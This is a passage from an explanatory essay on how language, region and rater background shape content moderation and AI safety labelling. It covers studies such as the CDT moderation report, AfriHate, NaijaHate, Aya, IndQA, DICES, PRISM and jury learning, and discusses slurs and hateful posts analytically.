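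The new rule also requires more judgment from reviewers, who previously had to recognise a word and a name. If a post shows the dead man with a rifle, they must now decide whether it reports his death or celebrates him, which may depend on local conventions for writing about the dead. Knowing the dialect is probably more useful than it was under the old rule.

### Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua

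The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, studied moderation in four languages for which developers have little training data. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. Across the project, the researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators, surveyed 562 frequent social media users, and held discussions with 39 language technology experts. For Maghrebi Arabic, they also ran focus groups with users.

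| Language | Countries studied | Who read the posts, according to interviews | Users reporting a removal or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | Moderators who covered the whole Arab world | 41% |
| Swahili | Kenya, Tanzania | Mostly Kenyans | 22% |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | Some moderators who saw only a machine translation into English | 58% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | A few moderators for many varieties | 42% |

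The last column doesn't measure errors, because users cannot always tell whether a removal was justified. Local digital rights groups distributed the survey, so it may have reached people unusually interested in censorship. A low figure can also mean that a platform moderates little. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they switched from Spanish to Quechua to post things that platforms would otherwise remove.

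The interviews are more informative about how posts reach moderators who don't know the dialect. Vendors in Kenya mostly hired Kenyans to avoid visa problems, so few Tanzanians moderated Swahili content. Arabic moderators had to pass a dialect test, but they described it as easy. One told Elswah that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. This is one person's impression, and speed probably mattered too, since a TikTok moderator described judging about 170 videos a day, spending 20 seconds to a minute on each.

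Researchers in the Maghreb also reported that vendors hired annotators who did not speak the local dialects to label training data. The AfriHate project, by contrast, had native speakers label hate speech in African languages. Users noticed that Instagram hid any comment containing "Allah Akbar", a phrase common in prayer and celebration. A researcher at a social media company guessed that nobody with the relevant background had been present when the model was trained.

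In other cases, the rules were the problem. Tamil users said that platforms failed to act on caste-based abuse because US-based policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators worked from a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so did not break any written rule. These moderators knew the language well but had little power to change the policy.

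### The case for uniform rules

Company representatives gave Elswah and colleagues several reasons for applying one policy worldwide. It is practical for millions or billions of posts, and two people who write the same thing about the same event get the same treatment. It also makes it easier to refuse a government that wants its critics silenced. Moderators liked having only one set of rules to learn, and policy staff found it easier to spot and correct mistakes.

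TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into regions with different moderation standards, and moderators often forgot which standard applied where. A woman in short sleeves was acceptable in a video from Tunisia but not in one from the Gulf. One moderator had instructions to estimate how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. Local rules can also stop people from challenging local norms, for instance on women's rights or homosexuality.

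There are also good arguments for central labelling. A large pool of Arabic-speaking reviewers can handle a sudden surge in posts better than a small team of Palestinians, and costs less than keeping spare reviewers for every dialect. A government or armed group may also find it harder to pressure a reviewer in another country than one who lives nearby.

Most of the arguments for uniform rules are compatible with matching posts to reviewers who understand them. A platform can give every moderator the same policy and still send Tunisian posts to Tunisians. Meta's dialect system seems to be a compromise of this kind, prioritising suitable reviewers while allowing for changes in demand. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, goes further by using moderators who know each country's norms to apply them, but it has only about three million users.

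A uniform rule can also reflect local assumptions. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company built its list of dangerous organisations by combining US, EU and British lists. Meta applied the list to all users, but it affected political discussion far more in Gaza than in Ohio.

### What platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and none specifically for Maltese or Irish. Its eight Croatian moderators also handled Serbian. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had some moderators for nearly every official EU language, while X, LinkedIn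 and Snapchat had large gaps.

Arabic is not an official EU language, so the requirement does not cover it. Even if it did, a count of Arabic speakers would not show how many understood Palestinian or Moroccan posts. Outside the EU, Meta publishes some information about its moderators' language skills for Türkiye.

Platforms are also relying less on human reviewers. TikTok's moderation staff for the EU had shrunk to 3,738 by the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the same six months, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. Many of those uploads may have been easy cases, so the percentage does not show that automation made more mistakes. But fewer human decisions also mean fewer new labels to check whether it did. Some companies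 now use language models, which can work directly from a written policy, even for Quechua.

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would now concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. This should reduce automatic mistakes about ordinary insults. It helps less when a classifier mistakes a post for support of terrorism, because terrorism is still among the severe violations. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how the changes applied to its products in Europe.

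Meta has also dropped a plan from the BSR review to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. The Oversight Board asked for figures on the accuracy of Meta's classifiers under the policy on dangerous organisations, in a form that people could compare across languages or regions. Meta says it will keep measuring accuracy but will not share the results because of "a number of limitations". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect has reduced wrongful removals.

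## AfriHate: hate speech labelled by native speakers of African languages

Many of the wrong decisions about Arabic posts came from reviewers who did not know the dialect. An obvious remedy is to have people label posts in their own language. For *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), native speakers labelled 90,437 Twitter posts in 15 languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. Many of the paper's 27 authors work at universities in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa.

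### Finding posts without a word list

The AfriHate team had far fewer resources for finding hate speech than a project on English, which can search Twitter for words from a large database of slurs. Twitter's tool for researchers could filter by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team could not filter for posts in Hausa.

The researchers first asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words. They then contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers to submit words through an anonymous form. The researchers added terms from two existing collections, and native speakers cleaned up the lists. The final lists ranged from 36 words for Swahili to 626 for Kinyarwanda. The researchers combined them with hashtags, user names and locations. They also trained a program to recognise each language, because existing programs often confuse African languages in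 social media posts.

Native speakers collected all the Kinyarwanda and Twi posts by hand. They searched partly through the accounts of public figures who often post abuse, so a filter trained on these posts may learn the habits of a few prolific posters.

A pilot showed that most of the Hausa posts were harmless, even though the team had found them by searching for hateful words. Such words can be harmless in some regions, as with *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight languages, the team therefore had annotators pick out posts that looked hateful or abusive before full labelling began. This saved work, but hateful posts that the annotators missed at this step could not enter the dataset.

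### One definition for 15 languages

Native speakers seem to have had less influence on the definitions than on the word lists. The published guideline is the same for every language. It defines hate as language that expresses hatred towards a group or individual because of race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or another characteristic. This includes threats of violence. The guideline defines abusive language as rude, insulting or belittling language meant to offend or harm an individual. Muhammad and colleagues do not describe how they agreed on this wording.

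Annotators also marked the target of each hateful post as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. One Yoruba post that insults everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party, is labelled hateful in AfriHate. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) used a guideline for Nigerian posts that does not protect political affiliation, so the same insult would probably count only as offensive. Two Yoruba speakers who agree on what the post means could therefore label it differently if they followed different guidelines.

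Crowdsourcing sites had too few speakers of these languages, so the AfriHate team recruited and trained its own annotators, with a native speaker in charge of quality for each language. The number of annotators per language ranged from three to 11, with Amharic having the most. In seven languages, including Hausa, Twi and Zulu, the same three people labelled every post.

A majority vote settled disputes, with two votes needed out of three, or three out of four. Where annotators had picked out posts in advance, that first judgment counted as one of the four votes. Muhammad and colleagues do not mention any discussion of disputed posts, but they published every annotator's labels, so other researchers can see which annotators were outvoted.

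| Language | Posts | Hateful | Abusive | Neutral | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 5,072 | 58.0% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 8 | 0.46 |
| Kinyarwanda | 4,722 | 26.8% | 24.3% | 48.9% | 3 | 0.81 |
| Swahili | 21,092 | 18.8% | 36.6% | 44.6% | 5 | 0.55 |
| Twi | 3,901 | 11.4% | 84.0% | 4.6% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Somali | 4,660 | 8.3% | 30.1% | 61.6% | 7 | 0.46 |
| Hausa | 6,644 | 5.2% | 35.2% | 59.6% | 3 | 0.75 |
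| Igbo | 5,003 | 5.0% | 70.2% | 24.8% | 6 | 0.80 |
| Zulu | 4,308 | 3.4% | 42.7% | 53.9% | 3 | 0.81 |

Across all 15 languages, 18% of the posts are hateful, 41% abusive and 41% neutral. These shares depend on how the team searched for posts, so they do not show that people who write in Tigrinya are more hateful than people who write in Zulu.

The agreement figures look high partly because the team used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that annotators choosing among three labels would agree by chance a third of the time, however common each label is. Under the two-label version, Ana and Ben, who agreed on 90 of 100 posts, would score 0.80 instead of 0.44. For Twi, where most posts are abusive, a measure that accounted for how common each label is would give roughly 0.40 instead of 0.75. For Kinyarwanda, where the labels are more evenly mixed, the figure would stay at about 0.80.

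### A post about Durban

One Zulu post warns that people who like "foreigner movies" and have dark skin should not even think of going to eThekwini. The annotators labelled it hateful, with ethnicity as the target, although this is hard to tell from the English translation.

The label makes sense to someone who knows the local history. eThekwini is the municipality that includes Durban, where mobs have attacked migrants from other African countries. The word translated as "foreigner" is *amakwerekwere*, an insulting name for those migrants, whom many South Africans associate with darker skin. The post therefore threatens people who look like African migrants, and the guideline counts threats of violence as hate.

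A sympathetic resident might write something similar to warn migrants away, but probably would not use the insult. An annotator who saw only the English translation would miss this clue. Someone who had learned Zulu abroad might know the word but not know why the author mentioned Durban.

### How the models scored

Muhammad and colleagues trained several small models on the labels and tested them on posts not used in training. The best was a version of AfroXLMR, a model built for African languages. Its average F1 score was 78 when trained on all 15 languages together and 76 when trained on each separately. Training on all the languages gave the best result for 11 of them.

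The researchers also gave general language models the definitions and asked them to label the posts. GPT-4o averaged about 62 with no examples and about 71 with 20. The best open model stayed below 60. In a breakdown by label, covering a single run of each model, the gap between AfroXLMR and GPT-4o was about six points.

More training data would probably help AfroXLMR with rare labels. The Yoruba dataset contains only 150 hateful posts. AfroXLMR scored 12 at recognising them, while GPT-4o scored 53. Both scores are rough estimates because there are so few posts.

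GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models still did better in English than they did on average in African languages, though Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic texts by topic almost as well as English ones. That task is much easier than recognising the threat in the post about Durban. The models the report tested, which also included GPT-4.1, are no longer among the best either.

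These scores don't measure what native speakers added, because AfriHate had no comparison group of outsiders labelling the same posts. It tested the models against its own annotators' labels, so a high score means only that a model learned to predict the label most of those annotators chose, including any mistakes they shared.

A fair comparison would need several groups working under the same guideline. For Zulu, these might include native speakers from Durban, native speakers from elsewhere, people who learned Zulu as adults, and people who read only a machine translation. A panel that included African migrants could then judge the posts that the groups labelled differently. AfriHate shows that researchers can build a hate speech dataset with native speakers for languages that crowdsourcing sites neglect, but it doesn't show how much worse the labels would have been without them.

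### Hate speech in a random sample

NaijaHate, a dataset of 35,976 Nigerian posts, tests how much a filter's score depends on how researchers choose the posts. The team collected about 6,000 posts by searching for slurs and the names of groups, or by using models to find posts that looked hateful. The other 30,000 were a random sample of Nigerian Twitter.

Of the posts the team found by keyword search, 33% were hateful, compared with only 0.16% of the random sample, or 49 posts. Average precision is high when a model ranks hateful posts above all others. The team's own model had an average precision of 83% on held-out posts from the collected data but only 34% on the random sample.

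Performance can fall so far because hateful posts are much rarer in a random sample. Suppose a filter catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 1,000 posts of which 330 are hateful, it flags 264 hateful posts and about 13 others, so 95% of its flags are right. In 100,000 random posts, only 160 are hateful. The same filter catches 128 of them but also flags about 2,000 harmless posts, so only 6% of its flags are right.

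This problem would affect AfriHate too, because its posts came from searches and selection. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators on Nigerian Twitter would need to read 9,200 flagged posts a day to catch 60% of hateful posts, and ten times as many to catch 76%. These estimates are uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful posts.

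NaijaHate also provides some evidence that local training data improves hate speech detection. The researchers trained copies of one model on different datasets and tested them on the random Nigerian posts. Average precision was 0.6% after training on American posts and 22.5% after training on NaijaHate. The American-trained copy gave high hate scores to posts containing the Hausa for "How are you", because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

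But training on two earlier Nigerian datasets gave only 1.9% and 3.3%. One covered only hate against Fulani herders, and the other drew on protests and an election. A good training set therefore needed to cover many kinds of hate as well as include Nigerian posts. The posts, guidelines and annotators all differed between datasets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the annotators' contribution either.

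### Volunteers who wrote for Aya

Aya, a project led by Cohere's research arm, asked fluent speakers to write and edit prompts and answers instead of judging text. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that the project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and produced a final dataset of 204,114 items in 65 languages. Some items cover subjects that few translated English datasets would contain, such as an Igbo speaker's explanation of how people celebrate the new yam festival and a Persian speaker's question about how many nests there are in a pigeon tower in the town of Meybod.

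The volunteers were spread very unevenly across languages. Malagasy has the most items, 14,597, while Kurdish has 79. Half the languages had 15 or fewer contributors. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote all the items. One person wrote all the items in Sindhi, and one person did in Zulu, so a model that learned Zulu from these demonstrations would learn how that volunteer writes it.

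More than two thirds of users were aged 18 to 35, and 68% were men. Contributors chose how much to write and earned points on a public leaderboard. One person who made 3,684 contributions in three languages often misunderstood the format, giving part of a text without an instruction as the prompt and its continuation as the answer.

Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a quality score and encouraged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, which made answers noticeably longer. In the final dataset, Yoruba answers are on average about 26 times as long as the prompts, whereas Japanese answers are shorter than the prompts. A model might learn from this that Yoruba speakers want long answers, when the difference may come from who volunteered and when.

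### Experts who wrote IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of knowledge about Indian culture, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company recruited 261 experts who knew particular subjects as well as the relevant language, including a Telugu screenwriter, a professor who studies Odishan temples and a chess grandmaster.

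For each question, an expert wrote an ideal answer and a scoring rubric. Other experts reviewed the work, and a language model scores new answers against the rubric.

Parameter reported at launch that GPT-5 scored below 40%. That score is more than a year old, so it is not a good guide to current models. It was low partly by design, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. OpenAI used GPT-5 among other models for some of this selection, which may have put it at a disadvantage against other companies' models. Scores in different languages aren't comparable, because the questions differ.

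OpenAI required its experts to speak both English and the language of their questions. This made checking easier but excluded people who know a region's customs and don't speak English. Poets and professors may also know less than a street vendor about everyday matters such as what people eat for breakfast.

### Speaking a language and knowing a community

IndQA's experts had to know their subject as well as the language, but annotation projects often require only fluency. This can cause serious mistakes in labelling hate speech, because speakers of one language may be divided by region, class, religion or politics.

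Native speakers may miss insults used in another region. Besides *aboki*, NaijaHate's word list includes *mallam*, "teacher", a mark of respect in northern Nigeria that southerners sometimes use as an insult for any northerner. Three fluent northerners could all mistake an insulting post containing it for a polite one. AfriHate's annotators came from varied backgrounds, but Muhammad and colleagues do not report where the three Hausa annotators lived. Five people labelled the posts in Swahili, a language spoken in seven countries.

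Insults about class are easier to overlook. One Hausa post in AfriHate calls someone an idiot and a "villager", and it is labelled abusive, with no target. The guideline has no category for class or rural origin, and educated annotators from a city might not notice that "villager" also insults rural people. Religion may matter too, because some Muslims in northern Nigeria call Christians *arne*, Hausa for "pagan", and Christians are likely to hear the word differently.

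Politics can divide speakers even more sharply. The writer of one Tigrinya post asks whether "these Tigrayans" have nobody like Bismarck, who unified Germany, and AfriHate labels the post as ethnic hatred. Tigrinya is the language of Ethiopia's Tigray region, but many people in Eritrea speak it too, and Eritrea's army fought Tigrayan forces from 2020 to 2022. The writer could be an Eritrean expressing contempt or a Tigrayan complaining about their own leaders. Tigrinya was one of the two languages with the lowest annotator agreement, though nobody has tested whether such divisions were the reason.

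The targets of hate speech also differ between countries that share a language. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label random posts from a single day, including 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. In India, 1.7% of posts were hateful, and 41% of those concerned religion. In Kenya, 0.2% were hateful, and none concerned religion. An English-speaking Kenyan could read the Indian posts but might not recognise an insult based on caste.

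NaijaHate tried to represent these divisions in its team by hiring a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman. Three of the four labelled each post, and all three agreed on 90% of posts. This is better than four people from Lagos, but one person cannot represent an ethnic group. A majority vote will also discard the Igbo man's answer if he alone recognises an insult to Igbo people.

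### Reading hate against one's own group

The people best placed to recognise an insult often belong to the group it attacks, so labelling it may distress them. Each of AfriHate's three Twi annotators had to read 3,721 posts that ended up with a hateful or abusive label. NaijaHate's four annotators must have read roughly 1,600 hateful posts each, including posts against their own ethnic groups.

AfriHate paid above the minimum wage and let annotators ask for help or quit at any time. NaijaHate explained the work beforehand and paid $12 an hour. Neither team measured how the work affected its annotators, so it is unclear whether these protections were enough.

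Letting annotators skip hate against their own group would spare them some distress, but it would leave those posts to people who know less about the insults. Hiring several annotators from each group would reduce the number of posts each has to read and provide more than one opinion from that group. NaijaHate had only one Igbo annotator, so if he had quit, no Igbo person would have labelled the remaining posts about Igbo people.

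## DICES and PRISM: what changes when each rater's background is recorded

A team with one annotator from each ethnic group can't tell whether an unusual label reflects the group or the person. To find out, it needs many raters to label the same item and a record of each rater's background. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of this kind that Google Research built for judging whether a chatbot's answers are safe. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.

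The DICES conversations have at most five turns, and in each one a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply. In one part of the dataset, 173 raters in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation. In the other part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations.

For the American part, the researchers wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 people whose work looked unreliable, which left 104 raters, 57 women and 47 men. Of these, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Ages were less balanced, with nearly half the raters from Generation Z.

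Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their rating for the conversation was "unsafe". About a third of the ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They report that disagreeing with the others unusually often was treated as one sign of an unreliable rater, which is a risky criterion for a dataset meant to preserve disagreement. Someone checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing the rater. In the American part, 17% to 21% of the Asian, Black, White and multiracial raters were removed, but none of the Latino raters were.

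### Where the groups differed

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. About 70% of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. But they picked this conversation to illustrate a disagreement, and the groups are small. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 60 percentage points.

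Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender alone made much clear difference to the ratings, but combinations of the two mattered more. The odds that an East Asian woman called a conversation unsafe were less than half those for a White man, while South Asian women gave fewer safe ratings than White raters of either sex. These estimates rest on few people, since the whole dataset has only 24 Asian raters outside the South Asian group. The paper contradicts itself on age. Its text says older raters gave fewer safe ratings, but the caption of one chart says they gave fewer unsafe ones.

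### A majority vote on the same conversation

Suppose a company asks 100 people, 80 White and 20 Black, whether the lynching conversation is safe, and they answer at the rates found in DICES. About 29 of the White raters and 14 of the Black raters call it unsafe. That is 43 votes out of 100, so the gold label is *safe*, even though most of the Black raters disagree.

Now suppose the company has 1,000 conversations that divide people in the same way. Random mistakes would go in both directions and partly cancel out, but a minority that consistently disagrees is outvoted every time, so all 1,000 gold labels are *safe*. A filter that learns these labels perfectly will score 100% on the company's test and contradict most Black raters on every conversation.

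With 60 Black raters and 40 White ones, the same opinions would produce 56 votes for unsafe, and every label would change. White raters were just under a quarter of the DICES panel, and the majority did call the conversation unsafe.

### Who is asked, and which model wins

The same problem arises when people choose between chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk in English with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The labelling was descriptive, so participants had no guideline on what makes an answer good. A survey recorded each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and values. The British and American samples roughly match the census, but the full sample still leans White, Western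 and educated.

The ranking of the models depended on the participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably due to chance, because the order of the top ten models also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

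The researchers then simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. They drew random panels from the American sample, had each panel pick the model it rated highest, and calculated how much other participants liked that model. Panels of ten picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. Compared with representative panels of the same size, all-male panels tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well.

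The choices of all-White panels pleased the American sample as a whole slightly more than those of representative panels did, but pleased its non-White members less. No panel could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings shouldn't be used to judge today's chatbots.

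Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) studied the answers on offer as well as the people choosing between them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries about everyday requests, such as travel tips or a wedding toast. Participants chose between the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 and three others. Two of these leaned in opposite directions on a question of values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, and the third was balanced.

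Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. A company that tested only Americans would conclude that most people want the default. Language may explain part of the difference, because the answers were written in English and then translated, and half the Indian participants read them in Hindi.

When people chose one of the other answers, their values varied widely within each country but hardly at all between countries. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the requests were ordinary. Large international surveys, which ask about God or abortion, do find national differences on the same scales.

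A varied group of raters also helps little if all the answers are alike. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if every model offers secular advice. When the researchers took four separate answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned traditional. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

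They also trained models to favour one set of values, some on ordinary answers and others on deliberately varied ones. The models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Those trained on the varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. In this test, GPT-4o rather than human raters chose the preferred answers and judged the results.

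Meta used the second method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for studying disagreement. In PRISM, two people rarely rated the same answers, so a difference in their scores may come from the answers rather than the raters. However, Community Alignment covers only five countries, far fewer than PRISM.

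### Predicting one person's label

All this suggests that a rater's background matters. A separate question is how well it predicts what a particular person will say.

Pei and Jurgens collected their offensiveness ratings as part of POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by a representative sample of 1,484 Americans. Besides rating Reddit comments, the annotators rated the politeness of emails, rewrote emails to make them more polite and answered questions about a text.

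On the five-point offensiveness scale, Black participants rated comments about 0.3 points higher than White participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.3 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels. On the questions about a text, however, people with graduate degrees scored about six points out of 100 higher than those who had finished only high school. A project should treat this gap in skill differently from a difference in opinion.

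The published analysis probably overstates the statistical significance of these gaps. Its model accounted for how offensive each comment was but not for how strict each rater was, even though each person rated about 50 comments. A few strict raters could therefore make a small group look stricter as a whole.

Even a real gap between groups is weak evidence about any one member, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. For the lynching conversation, guessing that every Black rater said unsafe and no White rater did would be right for 32 of the 48 people, compared with 25 if we guessed that everyone said unsafe. Guessing by race is still wrong for a third of the raters, even though this conversation was chosen for its large racial gap.

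In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether grouping people by background helps a model that already has examples of each person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their first model had a separate output for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, and a third kept that layer but shuffled people between groups at random. The table shows each version's F1 score for predicting individual labels.

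| Labels from | Individual outputs only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| People aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The versions did not differ significantly, and real groups did no better than made-up ones. Results for education and sexual orientation were similar. But the comments were general, and background may matter more when a text concerns the annotator's own group.

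In a later paper, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Llama 3, on five tasks, including ratings from DICES and POPQUORN. The model predicted a person's rating from the text plus either an ID number or the person's age, gender, race and education. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the demographic details helped somewhat and the ID number helped much more. Using both worked no better than using the ID number alone. Neither helped for people who weren't in the training data.

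The demographic details seem to have helped mainly by identifying individual raters. They improved predictions for raters with a unique combination of traits, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, but not consistently for raters with common combinations. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier project by Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite, that demographics were more useful than IDs, and they do not know why.

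*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also found that a Reddit user's own history, in the form of five past comments on similar matters, was more useful than demographic facts for predicting that user's verdicts on social norms. Demographic facts were more useful than anything else users had revealed about themselves.

These findings are compatible with real group differences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why with a formula for the error in predicting the average label of n people:

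expected squared error = (squared error in the predicted average) + σ²/n

Here σ² measures how much people differ for reasons that demographics can't explain. Suppose it is 0.25, and that ignoring a group's background puts the predicted average off by 0.1. Correcting that mistake reduces the squared error only slightly for one person, from 0.26 to 0.25, but reduces it from 0.0125 to 0.0025 for the average of 100 people.

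In their data, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's labels for the same text. In DICES, none explained more than 1.7%. Telling models about each rater's background did not consistently improve predictions of individual labels, but it did improve predictions of the share of all raters who would find a text offensive. Part of that improvement may come simply from making the predictions vary, since a model that knows nothing about the raters tends to predict the same answer for all of them, and its predicted share is therefore often close to zero or 100%.

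A company can reasonably use raters' backgrounds to decide whom to recruit, but using them to guess how an individual would have rated something is much harder to defend.

### Four ways to use disagreement

A company with varied raters still has to turn their answers into training data. Each of the methods below could start from the 43 votes out of 100 in the example.

A majority vote, which takes the label most raters chose, takes little work, works with three raters and suits any standard training method. But it discards the minority's judgment, as in the 1,000 conversations. In the American part of DICES, the majority label differed from the label Google's safety experts gave for 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts chose unsafe and most raters chose safe.

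**Soft labels.** The training target is the share of raters who chose a label, here p = 0.43. If the model predicts q, the usual penalty is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

which is smallest when q = p, so the model learns to predict the split. Wang and colleagues come close to testing this, since their training data included the share for each text, although their models also predicted each rater separately. After training, the best version's predicted shares had a mean squared error of 0.075, so they were typically off by about 27 percentage points. Soft labels also need many raters. With five raters, the share is typically off by 22 points through chance alone, and with 100 by five. They also don't record who disagreed. A share of 20% might mean scattered individuals, or every Black rater in the pool.

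**One output per annotator.** A shared language model turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and each annotator j has their own weights:

P(annotator j says unsafe) = σ(w_j · h + b_j)

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes this as one of three designs by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. The others train a separate model for each annotator or predict everyone's labels as a single list. Orlikowski and colleagues used the shared design in 2023, and the first column of their table gives its F1 scores. The design keeps each person's view, but it needs enough labels from each annotator (at least 20 in that experiment) and can't predict labels for anyone new. The company must also keep a record of each worker's opinions, and someone still has to decide how to combine 5,002 predictions.

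*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit by having the developer set the number of jury seats for each group. The system draws annotators from those groups to fill the seats, predicts each one's judgment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), each prediction combines information about the text, the individual and the individual's groups. Orlikowski and colleagues report that this combination predicted people's ratings substantially better than group information alone, but Gordon and colleagues did not compare it with individual information alone.

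The verdict can depend on the jury's racial makeup. With two Black and ten White jurors, about five of 12 would call the lynching conversation unsafe. With eight Black and four White jurors, about seven would. Jury learning makes the developer choose the makeup openly, whereas in a majority vote it depends on who happened to sign up. But the jurors never see the text, because a model predicts their votes. If it predicts Black annotators' ratings badly, adding seats for them will not increase their influence.

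### Accuracy or legitimacy

A representative group of raters may produce more accurate labels. Another reason to want one is that people who have to live with a rule should have some say in it, even if their say changes nothing. If Black and White raters always gave identical labels, only this second reason for recruiting both would remain.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the two reasons are intertwined. People in different social positions notice different things, and comparing their views exposes blind spots. Their example is the study of primates, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly through males until more women entered the field. They say that letting many moral views into the process makes the result less objective only if "objective" means free of moral values. They use a broader definition from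 the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which objectivity is a basis for trust, and argue that including more perspectives can increase objectivity in this sense.

The two reasons can still conflict, as with the all-White panels in PRISM. Someone who cared only about average satisfaction would choose those panels over representative ones because the average is slightly higher. But non-White users would get a model they liked less and had no part in choosing, and the higher average would not fix either problem.

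The case for legitimacy also has a weakness, because nobody elected the raters to represent them. Assuming that the 23 Black raters in DICES speak for Black Americans would be another ecological fallacy. A panel that mirrors the population also lets the majority outvote everyone else. Kirk and colleagues value participation as a matter of justice but call it "thin", because the people who give feedback do not usually share in the profits. They also doubt that every preference deserves to count, since people may like chatbots that seem human despite evidence that such chatbots can do harm.

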